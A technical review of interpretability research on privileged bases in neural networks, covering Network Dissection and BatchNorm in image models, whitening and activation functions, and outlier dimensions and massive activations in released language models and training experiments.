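The networks in these experiments are mostly convolutional. Each filter in a layer slides over the image and produces a map of its responses, called a channel. At each position, the channel values form an activation vector, so each channel is a coordinate. For such networks, Ioffe and Szegedy compute one mean and one variance per channel, across all positions and images in the batch.

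### Matching channels to concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures interpretability without asking people to judge every channel. It combines several image collections into one dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

For each channel, they find the cutoff that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image, mark the region $M$ above the cutoff, and compare it with the region $L$ that carries a concept's label:

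$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

The sums run over the images. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, is above 0.04. If a channel passes this threshold for several concepts, only the best match counts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect, called its number of unique detectors.

This threshold is low: if the marked region and the concept cover equally many pixels, an overlap of about 8% is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked human raters about the channels of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. For the channels in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In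 the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. A detector in this sense tends to respond to its concept, but it may also respond to other things, and a channel that responds to something missing from the labels is not counted as a detector.

### Rotating a layer destroys its detectors

Earlier work had found that random mixtures of channels were as interpretable as the channels themselves. To test this, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer, conv5. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

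Rotating the layer loses no information, since the inverse rotation recovers the original exactly. The concepts therefore lined up with the original channels far more often than the layer's information alone can explain.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors dropped in both. They also froze the lower layers of the scene network and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the upper layers could learn the task almost equally well from either set of axes.

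### Adding BatchNorm

Bau and colleagues trained several variants of AlexNet on images from 205 scene categories. Three standard networks started from different random weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. A variant with BatchNorm at every convolutional layer reached 50.5% but had clearly fewer detectors.

The three standard runs agree, so an unlucky starting point is an unlikely explanation. Still, one network is a small sample, and the paper reports the size of the drop only in a chart.

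Training with BatchNorm must have produced different filters, because BatchNorm's rescaling alone would not lower the count. Multiplying a channel by a positive number multiplies its cutoff by the same number, and adding a constant to every value shifts the cutoff by that constant, so the marked region stays the same in both cases.

Networks with BatchNorm can still have many detectors. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors and DenseNet came next, ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet and DenseNet both use BatchNorm, but they also differ from AlexNet in depth and width, so this comparison cannot isolate BatchNorm's effect. Width matters a good deal. Tripling the number of channels in AlexNet's conv5, along with a change to the layers above it, produced many more detectors at similar accuracy. VGG had the most detectors relative to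 its number of channels.

A limited search found no later study that repeats the detector count with and without BatchNorm. The closest is *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study. The team added BatchNorm to all five convolutional layers of a scene-trained AlexNet, then removed one channel at a time and recorded the largest loss of accuracy in any single class. With BatchNorm, these losses were smaller in every layer, although overall accuracy was similar. Individual channels thus carried less class-specific information. This fits the earlier result, but the experiment did not directly measure interpretability.

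The same paper did count detectors for another training change, channel dropout, which switches off a random half of conv5's channels in each batch. It greatly reduced the number of interpretable channels and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Like BatchNorm, channel dropout acts on each coordinate separately, so it is not rotation-equivariant. An operation can therefore depend on the axes and still make individual coordinates less meaningful. In this case, dropout made the network spread information across channels, presumably because any one of them might be missing.

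### Selectivity for classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, reached a similar result with other measurements. They trained 11-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and compared four networks with BatchNorm to four without. As they set more and more channels to zero in random order, the networks with BatchNorm consistently kept more of their accuracy.

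This result alone does not show that BatchNorm makes the axes less special. The comparison removed only channels, and the BatchNorm networks might also have coped better with the loss of random directions. Generalization could also explain part of the difference. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with identical architecture, the five that generalized best withstood the loss of channels better than the five that generalized worst.

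Morcos and colleagues then measured how strongly each channel favoured one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's mean response to the class that activates it most on average, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean response to all the other classes. A large fraction of channels were highly selective without BatchNorm. Selectivity was substantially lower with BatchNorm, but the channels had higher mutual information with the class, meaning that a channel's value gave more information about an image's class.

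These two findings can look contradictory. Two invented channels for the ten CIFAR-10 classes show how both can be true:

| Channel's response | Selectivity | Mutual information with class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for airplanes, 0 for everything else | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 5 for cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, 0 for everything else | 0.38 | 1 bit |

The airplane channel determines an image's class when it is active, but it is active for only a tenth of the images. The other channel always narrows the ten classes to five.

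The example also shows why class selectivity is a poor measure of interpretability. The less selective channel could detect four-legged animals, which a person could easily name, and a channel selective for airplanes might really respond to blue sky. Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Their experiment supports the view that BatchNorm spreads class information over more channels, but it doesn't show whether those channels are harder to interpret.

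They also concluded that studying highly selective channels may be misleading, because removing such channels did no more damage than removing others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that average accuracy hides the damage. When they removed a channel that responded to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet, accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%.

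They also compared channels with random directions, in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last stage of an 18-layer ResNet. In both networks, removing a channel typically hurt the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Since ResNets use BatchNorm, this is evidence that BatchNorm does not make channels equivalent to arbitrary mixtures of channels, even if it reduces how much information each one carries about a class.

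### Does BatchNorm free the axes to rotate?

Bau and colleagues suggested that detectors may be lost because BatchNorm "whitens" the activations, which lets the network easily rotate its axes during training. The result could resemble the random rotation that destroyed most of conv5's detectors.

BatchNorm does not whiten activations, because it leaves correlations between coordinates in place. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of points close to the line $y = x$, which still lie close to that line after BatchNorm centres and rescales them. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) reports that correlations between channels were still relatively strong after a BatchNorm layer in a trained ResNet.

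Full whitening would not make rotation free either, because the activation function that follows still depends on the axes.

A weaker version of the idea could still be right. Equal variances might make it easier for training to drift from one set of axes to another, with the weights adapting as it does. Bau and colleagues did not test this. The results of Morcos and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that BatchNorm favours solutions in which many channels share the information about each class, which could reduce the number of detectors without any rotation. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking the axes through training, which none of these experiments did.

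### Layers that really whiten

The effect of rotational freedom can be seen more directly in networks with true whitening layers. Whitening has no unique solution, because if a matrix $W$ whitens the activations, so does $QW$ for any rotation $Q$. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of rotation can determine whether a network learns at all.

PCA whitening, a standard method, finds the perpendicular directions along which a batch varies, sorts them from most to least variance, and uses them as the new axes. If $D$ holds these directions as columns and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, the whitening matrix is $\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top$. The sorting is a problem because small changes in variance can reorder the axes. Suppose one batch has variance 1.1 along direction $a$ and 1.0 along direction $b$, and the next batch has the reverse. The first coordinate then represents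 $a$ in one batch and $b$ in the next, while the weights applied to it stay nearly the same.

Huang and colleagues call this stochastic axis swapping. A four-layer network they trained with PCA whitening to recognize handwritten digits performed about as well as random guessing. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) also notes that training with PCA whitening hardly converges.

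The remedy is to rotate the whitened activations back, which makes the full transform $D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top$. This is ZCA whitening, the same $C^{-1/2}$ formula that Ioffe and Szegedy had considered. It keeps each coordinate as close as possible to its original value, so the axes no longer swap from batch to batch. In four comparisons on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues applied it to groups of 16 channels, and test error was 0.38 to 1.44 percentage points lower than with BatchNorm.

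PCA and ZCA whitening produce activations with identical variances and correlations, and differ only by a rotation. Yet training failed with PCA whitening, while ZCA whitening improved on BatchNorm. Whitening alone does not determine the axes, but later layers depend on the axes staying consistent during training. This suggests that a network cannot easily adjust to changing axes, at least when they change abruptly. However, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and training speed, and did not examine what the channels represented.

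Chen and colleagues turned the rotational freedom to advantage. Their method, concept whitening, first whitens a layer and then chooses a rotation that lines up its axes with concepts from a labelled set of images. If $\psi(x)$ is the whitened activation and $X_j$ contains $n_j$ examples of concept $j$, they look for perpendicular axes $q_1,\dots,q_k$ of length 1 that maximize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\in X_j} q_j^\top\,\psi(x).$$

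Images of airplanes should score high on the airplane axis, images of beds on the bed axis, and so on. Training holds the rotation fixed while the network learns to classify images, then updates the rotation after every 20 batches to improve its match with the concepts.

Chen and colleagues replaced one BatchNorm layer with a concept whitening layer in each of four trained scene classifiers, then trained for only one more pass over the data. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. In an 18-layer ResNet, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 with concept whitening. The new axes generally identified their concepts better than the best single channel of the standard network.

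An axis labelled with a concept does not necessarily represent that concept. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer, the airplane axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. A layer this early cannot recognize an airplane, so the axis represented colours that often accompany one. Even so, whitening need not make channels uninterpretable, because it leaves the choice of axes open, and here Chen and colleagues used labelled examples to choose them.

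### Activation functions as a source of alignment

The detectors in the standard AlexNet appeared without BatchNorm and without any concept labels in training, so something else must have aligned them with the channels. The obvious candidate is the elementwise activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests its influence in networks without normalization, to avoid introducing other preferred axes. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) summarizes the finding that activations tended to gather around the directions privileged by the activation function and shifted with those directions when they changed.

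Bird then compared activation functions with and without preferred axes. The ordinary version of tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, acts on each coordinate separately. The isotropic version acts only on the length of the vector:

$$f_{\text{iso}}(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Ordinary tanh and the isotropic version agree only for vectors that lie along a coordinate axis. For example, ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into about (0.995, 0.999), which is almost exactly on the diagonal. The isotropic version is rotation-equivariant and gives about (0.60, 0.80), which points in the original direction.

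Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR images. The main experiment used five networks with each version of tanh and examined a layer of 18 coordinates. No activation function came before this layer, so the limits of tanh could not shape its values directly. To look for alignment, Bird kept, for each pair of coordinate axes, the activations with more than 75% of their length in the plane of that pair.

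With ordinary tanh, the activations concentrated in narrow beams along the axes or diagonally between them. The number that passed the 75% test rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 at the end. With isotropic tanh, that number stayed near 2,000 and the activations were spread more smoothly. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, differed from its isotropic version in the same way. Some isotropic networks also formed clusters, but these were generally not aligned with the coordinate axes.

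Only the activation function changed, so this is good evidence that an elementwise function can create a privileged basis in the statistical sense, even in a layer before it. The beams do not show that the coordinates mean anything to a person. Some beams ran between the axes, where no single coordinate would capture them.

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) warns that BatchNorm and LayerNorm bring preferred axes back into an isotropic network, while RMSNorm does not. The warning is too broad for LayerNorm, which without its gain singles out only the all-ones direction and no individual neuron. RMSNorm's drawback is that it gives every vector the same length, so an isotropic tanh that follows it multiplies every vector by the same number and adds no nonlinearity. The paper recommends dividing by the average vector length in the batch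 instead, which keeps the differences in length between examples.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to work with arbitrary axes. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 92% accuracy, then rotated one layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell sharply, by about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

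In the AlexNet experiment, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points after rotation and retraining. The results differ because the two studies applied the rotation at different points in the network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues rotated conv5's output after ReLU and pooling, and the next layer began with a learned matrix that could undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated before the activation function, so ReLU discarded different parts of each vector, which no later matrix could recover.

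A network can depend on particular axes even if other sets of axes would also have worked. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random initial weights and matched their neurons to maximize the total correlation. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Each training run therefore divided the information among neurons differently, and a neuron in one network need not have a counterpart in another.

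The early layers seem to strongly influence which division a network adopts. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights, the neurons in the two networks matched considerably better. This happened in both a convolutional network with a residual stream and a transformer trained on images.

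## Outlier dimensions observed in released language models

In most language models that researchers have examined, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. This happens even though the stream, unlike the channels of an image network, has no activation function acting directly on it. Much of the evidence comes from work on making models smaller or more efficient to run.

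### Two coordinates that BERT depends on

BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018, is post-norm, so each layer ends with a LayerNorm whose output is the residual stream. Setting one coordinate's gain and shift to zero therefore zeroes that coordinate in the layer's output.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched each layer for coordinates whose gain and shift both lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's average. They kept those that qualified in at least half of the layers, and loosened the rule for two of the six models. BERT-base, which has 768 coordinates, had two outliers, numbers 308 and 381. Disabling both in all 12 layers changes only 48 of about 110 million parameters, but it nearly doubles the model's loss on Wikipedia text:

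| Model | Outlier dimensions | Loss, full model | Loss, random coordinates disabled | Loss, outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

For RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, this means that the typical probability given to the correct word falls from about 14% to 0.04%.

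Disabling the outliers does more harm than disabling the largest gains or shifts wherever they occur, because the outliers sit at the same coordinates in layer after layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT-base, along with the matching shifts, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the largest shifts instead raised it to 3.42.

BERT can also learn to work without the two coordinates. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered its score by at most 2.9 points on any task, compared with up to 44 points when they were disabled afterward.

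The position of the outliers seems to be an accident of training. Two copies of BERT-base published in different repositories have outliers at different coordinates and with different signs. This fits the symmetry argument that reordering the coordinates does not change what a transformer can compute, so the architecture does not favour coordinate 308 over any other.

### Token frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of an outlier coordinate in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base correlated with the token's frequency in the training data. The correlation was much weaker for random coordinates. Disabling the outliers also removed a pattern in which most tokens attend to punctuation and to BERT's special marker tokens.

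To test whether frequency causes outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. They then measured accuracy on a task that asks whether one sentence follows logically from another:

| Training text | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
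| A separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| A separator after every sentence, with many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last model supports the frequency explanation, since flattening the token distribution nearly eliminated the effect. Puccetti and colleagues caution that this model was worse to begin with, which could account for part of the difference. The second model is harder to explain because its outlier was more damaging, even though it was trained on roughly a tenth as many separators, which are among the most common tokens. They suggest that a model with only one effective outlier relies on it more heavily.

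They conclude that the skewed distribution of tokens is responsible, not the transformer architecture as such. Three training runs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and their own finding of two outlier dimensions in a vision transformer counts against it, because that model processes image patches and has no word frequencies. Disabling both dimensions lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

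### Outliers and model size

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered the same phenomenon in *LLM.int8()* while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers. The simplest 8-bit method divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 equal steps on each side of zero. The steps are about 0.03 wide if the largest value is 3.5, but about 0.47 wide if one coordinate reaches 60. Every value within about 0.24 of zero is then rounded to zero.

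They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They applied this rule to ten models from three developers, six of which appear here:

| Model | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% |
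| Meta | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Meta | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% |

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for seven random dimensions.

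Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift in the spread of outliers between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the models at those two sizes come from different developers, who used different software. Meta's models include none between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the change could have been gradual. The spread of outliers changed smoothly when plotted against perplexity instead of size, which suggests that it depends on how well a model predicts text and not just on its parameter count.

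In a model with 13 billion parameters, the outlier dimensions caused the simplest 8-bit method to raise perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 8-bit version of the model half its size. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and everything else in 8 brought perplexity back to 12.45.

These measurements come from the inputs to the attention matrices and the first MLP matrix. In a pre-norm model, those inputs have passed through normalization and its gain, so they are not the raw sizes of the residual stream's coordinates.

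### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found much larger values in the stream itself, but at only a few tokens. They call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median magnitude or more. They looked for such values in 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each:

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
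|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

These figures are strong evidence of a privileged basis in the statistical sense. Hidden states in LLaMA2-7B have 4,096 coordinates. If a vector of length 2,622 pointed in a random direction, its coordinates would have a typical magnitude of about 41, and the largest would rarely exceed 200.

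The outlier values hardly depend on the input text. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest in magnitude averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. The values appear abruptly, in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B, and stay nearly constant until the last few layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their onset to a single input coordinate of one MLP block. Setting the values to zero where they first appear raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Fixing them at their averages left it at 4.88, so the model's performance depends on the values being present but not on their small variations.

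Massive activations are distinct from outlier dimensions. Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the outlier criterion from *LLM.int8()* to the two LLaMA2 models. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, none of which had massive activations. The same separation appears in vision transformers. One of them, MAE, had no massive activations, but its coordinate 927 was large for every token.

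### Models released from 2024 to 2026

Newer models sometimes have one phenomenon without the other, and sometimes have both in the same coordinate. Qiu and colleagues, most of them on the team that develops the Qwen models, examined four large pre-norm models. They ran the same texts through each one, averaged the size of every coordinate over all tokens and layers, and sorted the coordinates by the result:

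| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | Above 1,000 in coordinates 1806 and 1423 | Coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None; the largest value is 38.5 | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None on the tokens of the text | None reported | Yes |

The separation in LLaMA2 does not hold in every model. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 takes an extreme value at the first token and is also large for most other tokens, while Qiu and colleagues report only a token-specific extreme value for coordinate 1806.

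Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS modify the attention block in ways that weaken or remove attention sinks. Qwen3-Next can scale down the output of attention directly, and GPT-OSS gives each attention computation a learned sink, so that no real token has to serve as one. Both models still have outlier dimensions, which suggests that these dimensions are not merely a side effect of attention sinks.

A broader survey casts doubt on one entry in the table. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 models from eight families. In the smaller GPT-OSS model (20 billion parameters), they recorded a value of 43,008, which easily qualifies as a massive activation because it is more than 7,000 times the median for its token. The hundredth-largest value at the same location was 42,240, so the maximum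 was not an isolated reading.

Qiu and colleagues do not state which size of GPT-OSS they examined, so the two teams may have measured different models. The extreme values might also occur only at tokens that their texts did not contain. Averaging over layers is a less likely explanation, because the survey found that large values in GPT-OSS persist through many consecutive layers. Until someone explains the discrepancy, Qwen3-Next and the LLaMA2 models are better evidence than GPT-OSS that outlier dimensions and massive activations are distinct.

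Chen and colleagues (2026) count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations, which may be slightly too high. The values they list for two of the 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, are about 59 and 742 times the median, below their threshold of 1,000. The four models that fail their test are Qwen2.5-1.5B and three of the four Qwen3.5 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has values near 8,000, but the median for the same token is 13.9, so the ratio is also below 1,000.

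The largest values do not simply grow with model size. Qwen3.5-27B peaks at 167, while Gemma 3 27B reaches 696,320. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their MLP parameters for each token, peaked 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use all of them. Longer training can raise the peak, which in one model family grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

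Normalization may contribute to Gemma 3's extreme values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes an investigation that traced values above 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, to successive normalization layers, the last of which produced excessively large outputs. Gemma 3 normalizes each block's output as well as its input, so the gain of the output normalization directly affects how much the block adds to the residual stream. In an ordinary pre-norm model, the gain affects only the copy of the stream that the next block reads.

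A coordinate can have a large maximum without being large for most tokens, so we cannot tell from the broader survey how common outlier dimensions are. Neither survey covers closed models such as Claude or Gemini, whose activations outsiders cannot record.

### The learned gains at outlier dimensions

In several models, normalization gains are unusually small at outlier dimensions, the opposite of what we might expect if normalization layers had a simple role in creating outliers. Qiu and colleagues report gains as low as 0.006 at these dimensions, compared with an average of about 1, though they do not name the model. In a model they trained themselves, the gain at coordinate 304, an outlier dimension, fell as low as 0.004.

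Suppose an outlier coordinate has the value 30 after RMSNorm's division and an ordinary one has the value 0.9. With gains of 0.006 and 1, the next matrix receives 0.18 and 0.9, so the outlier is now the smaller of the two. It still affects the block indirectly, because it increased the divisor that shrank every other coordinate. Qiu and colleagues argue that this rescaling is the purpose of outlier dimensions, and they test the claim in training experiments.

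*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a vision model with 7 billion parameters. A few coordinates grew with depth and were largest in the output layer, where the final LayerNorm had learned to scale them down substantially. Removing them from the trained model made little difference, unlike in BERT, but suppressing them during training reduced performance.

Other models do not follow this pattern. The gains in BERT-base vary by coordinate and layer:

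| Layer of BERT-base | Average gain | Gain at 308 | Gain at 381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.82 | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Coordinate 381 has a below-average gain in every layer, while 308 has the largest gain of all 768 coordinates in layers 8 to 11 and the smallest in layer 12. Because BERT is post-norm, these gains act directly on the residual stream. A coordinate with a small gain can still be large in the output if its value before the gain was large enough, or if the learned shift adds to it. Kovaleva and colleagues found that both gains and shifts contribute, to degrees that vary by layer.

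In pre-norm models, the gain can also enlarge coordinates. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, concluded from LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models that multiplying by the gain increases the number of outlier coordinates. They looked at the vector that enters the attention matrices, after normalization, whereas Qiu and colleagues identified outliers in the stream before normalization. Both results can be true, because gains may shrink the coordinates that are largest in the stream while enlarging others. The outliers in *LLM.int8()* were still large after normalization, so tiny gains cannot have suppressed them.

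Evidence about individual gains in older models is patchy. Sun and colleagues (2024) cite earlier reports of extreme LayerNorm parameters in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, and note that the one in LLaMA2-13B is at coordinate 2100, which also has massive activations. They credit the GPT-2 finding to *BERT Busters*, by Kovaleva and colleagues, but in its GPT-2 experiment *BERT Busters* disabled weights in the MLP's output matrix, not in LayerNorm. Disabling one coordinate in that matrix raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

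A small gain also does not prove that a coordinate has little effect on a block, since only the product of the gain and the next weight matters. A gain of 0.006 followed by weights 100 times their usual size would pass on 60% of the usual signal. Researchers would have to measure the gain and the weights together to learn how much an outlier dimension affects a block.

### Correlation between gains and outliers

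These observations establish that the residual stream of many trained models has a privileged basis, and that gains are often unusual at the outlier coordinates. They don't show whether an unusual gain made a coordinate grow or training adjusted the gain because the coordinate had already grown. Adam could also cause both, because its updates depend on the coordinate axes.

Setting a coordinate's LayerNorm gain and shift to zero in BERT removes the coordinate regardless of why it was large. The resulting damage shows that the model relies on the coordinate, but it doesn't show that LayerNorm made it large.

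The timing is also inconclusive. When Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model, the gains and shifts began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss started to fall. Puccetti and colleagues point out that warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, also ended then. Any of these changes could have prompted the others.

Comparing released models cannot separate the possible causes of outlier dimensions, because the models differ in too many ways. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-235B, for example, have different attention blocks and different sizes. Isolating the effect of the gains or the optimizer requires training models that are alike in everything else.

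## Training experiments on why outliers align with coordinates

Researchers can look for the cause of outlier dimensions by training language models that differ in only one respect. The symmetry proofs show that only a few things can privilege the coordinate axes in a pre-norm transformer: the mean subtraction and gains of the normalization layers, the initialization, floating-point rounding and Adam. The experiments suggest that Adam is the main cause, but that per-coordinate gains can also align outliers with the axes even when the optimizer doesn't privilege them.

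### Normalization layers without preferred axes

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues began with an ordinary LayerNorm model of 200 million parameters. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and flagged every residual stream coordinate that ever exceeded 6 in magnitude. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. The rule in *LLM.int8()* finds far fewer because it also requires a coordinate to be large for at least 6% of tokens.

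They then trained the same model with their single-gain RMSNorm, which has no preferred axes. This version performed as well as the LayerNorm model, and its activations had equally heavy or slightly heavier tails. Outliers can therefore form without mean subtraction or per-coordinate gains.

He and colleagues reached the same conclusion with models of about 130 million parameters, trained on computer code with AdamW. Outliers developed with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and gain-free RMSNorm, and kurtosis was highest with gain-free RMSNorm. Outliers also developed in pre-norm and post-norm models.

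In that comparison, the paper reports that peak kurtosis rises more than four orders of magnitude above its value at initialization, which cannot be right as stated. Per-coordinate kurtosis ranges from 1 to the width of the model, which is 768 here, so it can rise by slightly less than three orders of magnitude at most. Kurtosis minus 1 could rise by four orders because it can start very close to zero, but the paper's formula does not subtract the 1. The error, if it is one, does not affect the ranking of the normalization layers.

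In a third comparison, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025, *From Attention to Activation*) trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with Adam. Kurtosis was 230 with one gain per coordinate and 140 with a single gain. The three studies disagree about whether removing per-coordinate gains strengthens or weakens outliers, but outliers appeared without those gains in all three.

### Rotating a finished model

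The next possible explanation was floating-point rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 0.5 comes out as 256. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, which would explain why outliers align with coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on their trained single-gain model by applying random rotations to the residual stream and the matrices that read from or write to it. These rotations would not change the output in exact arithmetic. They tended to raise the loss, but only by a tiny amount compared with the baseline of about 3.02. Retraining the model from a different random seed changed the loss much more.

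The experiment shows that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream and weights together, as theory permits. Some later accounts of this work incorrectly claim that one cannot. Training with Adam, however, does depend on the axes.

The result is also consistent with the severe damage caused by deleting outlier coordinates in BERT. Deletion removes a large part of the activation vector, whereas rotation keeps all of it and spreads it over many coordinates. The trained model depends on the large component but not on its alignment with an axis.

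### Training with rotations in place

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. If $h$ is the stream, $n$ the normalization and $F_i$ the computation of block $i$, the two designs are

$$\text{shared:}\quad h \leftarrow h + R^\top F_i\bigl(R\,n(h)\bigr),\qquad\qquad \text{independent:}\quad h \leftarrow h + B_i^\top F_i\bigl(A_i\,n(h)\bigr).$$

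The shared design uses one rotation $R$ throughout. The independent design uses a different rotation for every read and every write, so the blocks work in unrelated axes. Both models trained as well as the baseline, apart from slight differences that faded within about a billion tokens. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both models.

The shared model still had outliers. When the researchers measured its activations after the rotation $R$, just before the MLP's first matrix, the tails were about as heavy as in the baseline. In the independent model, activations at the same point had only slight tails, mostly in the early layers.

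Some algebra explains the shared result. Let $u = Rh$ be the stream as the blocks receive it. Since $n$ commutes with rotations, multiplying the update by $R$ gives

$$u \leftarrow u + F_i\bigl(n(u)\bigr),$$

which is the baseline model. With exact arithmetic, the two models would have identical weights and gradients at every step. They differ only in the axes along which the computer stores and adds up the stream. If rounding in those sums caused the alignment, the outliers should have lined up with the stored axes, but they lined up with the axes of the weight matrices instead. This is strong evidence against rounding in the stream. For the same reason, the shared design cannot separate Adam from any other cause that depends on the axes of the weights.

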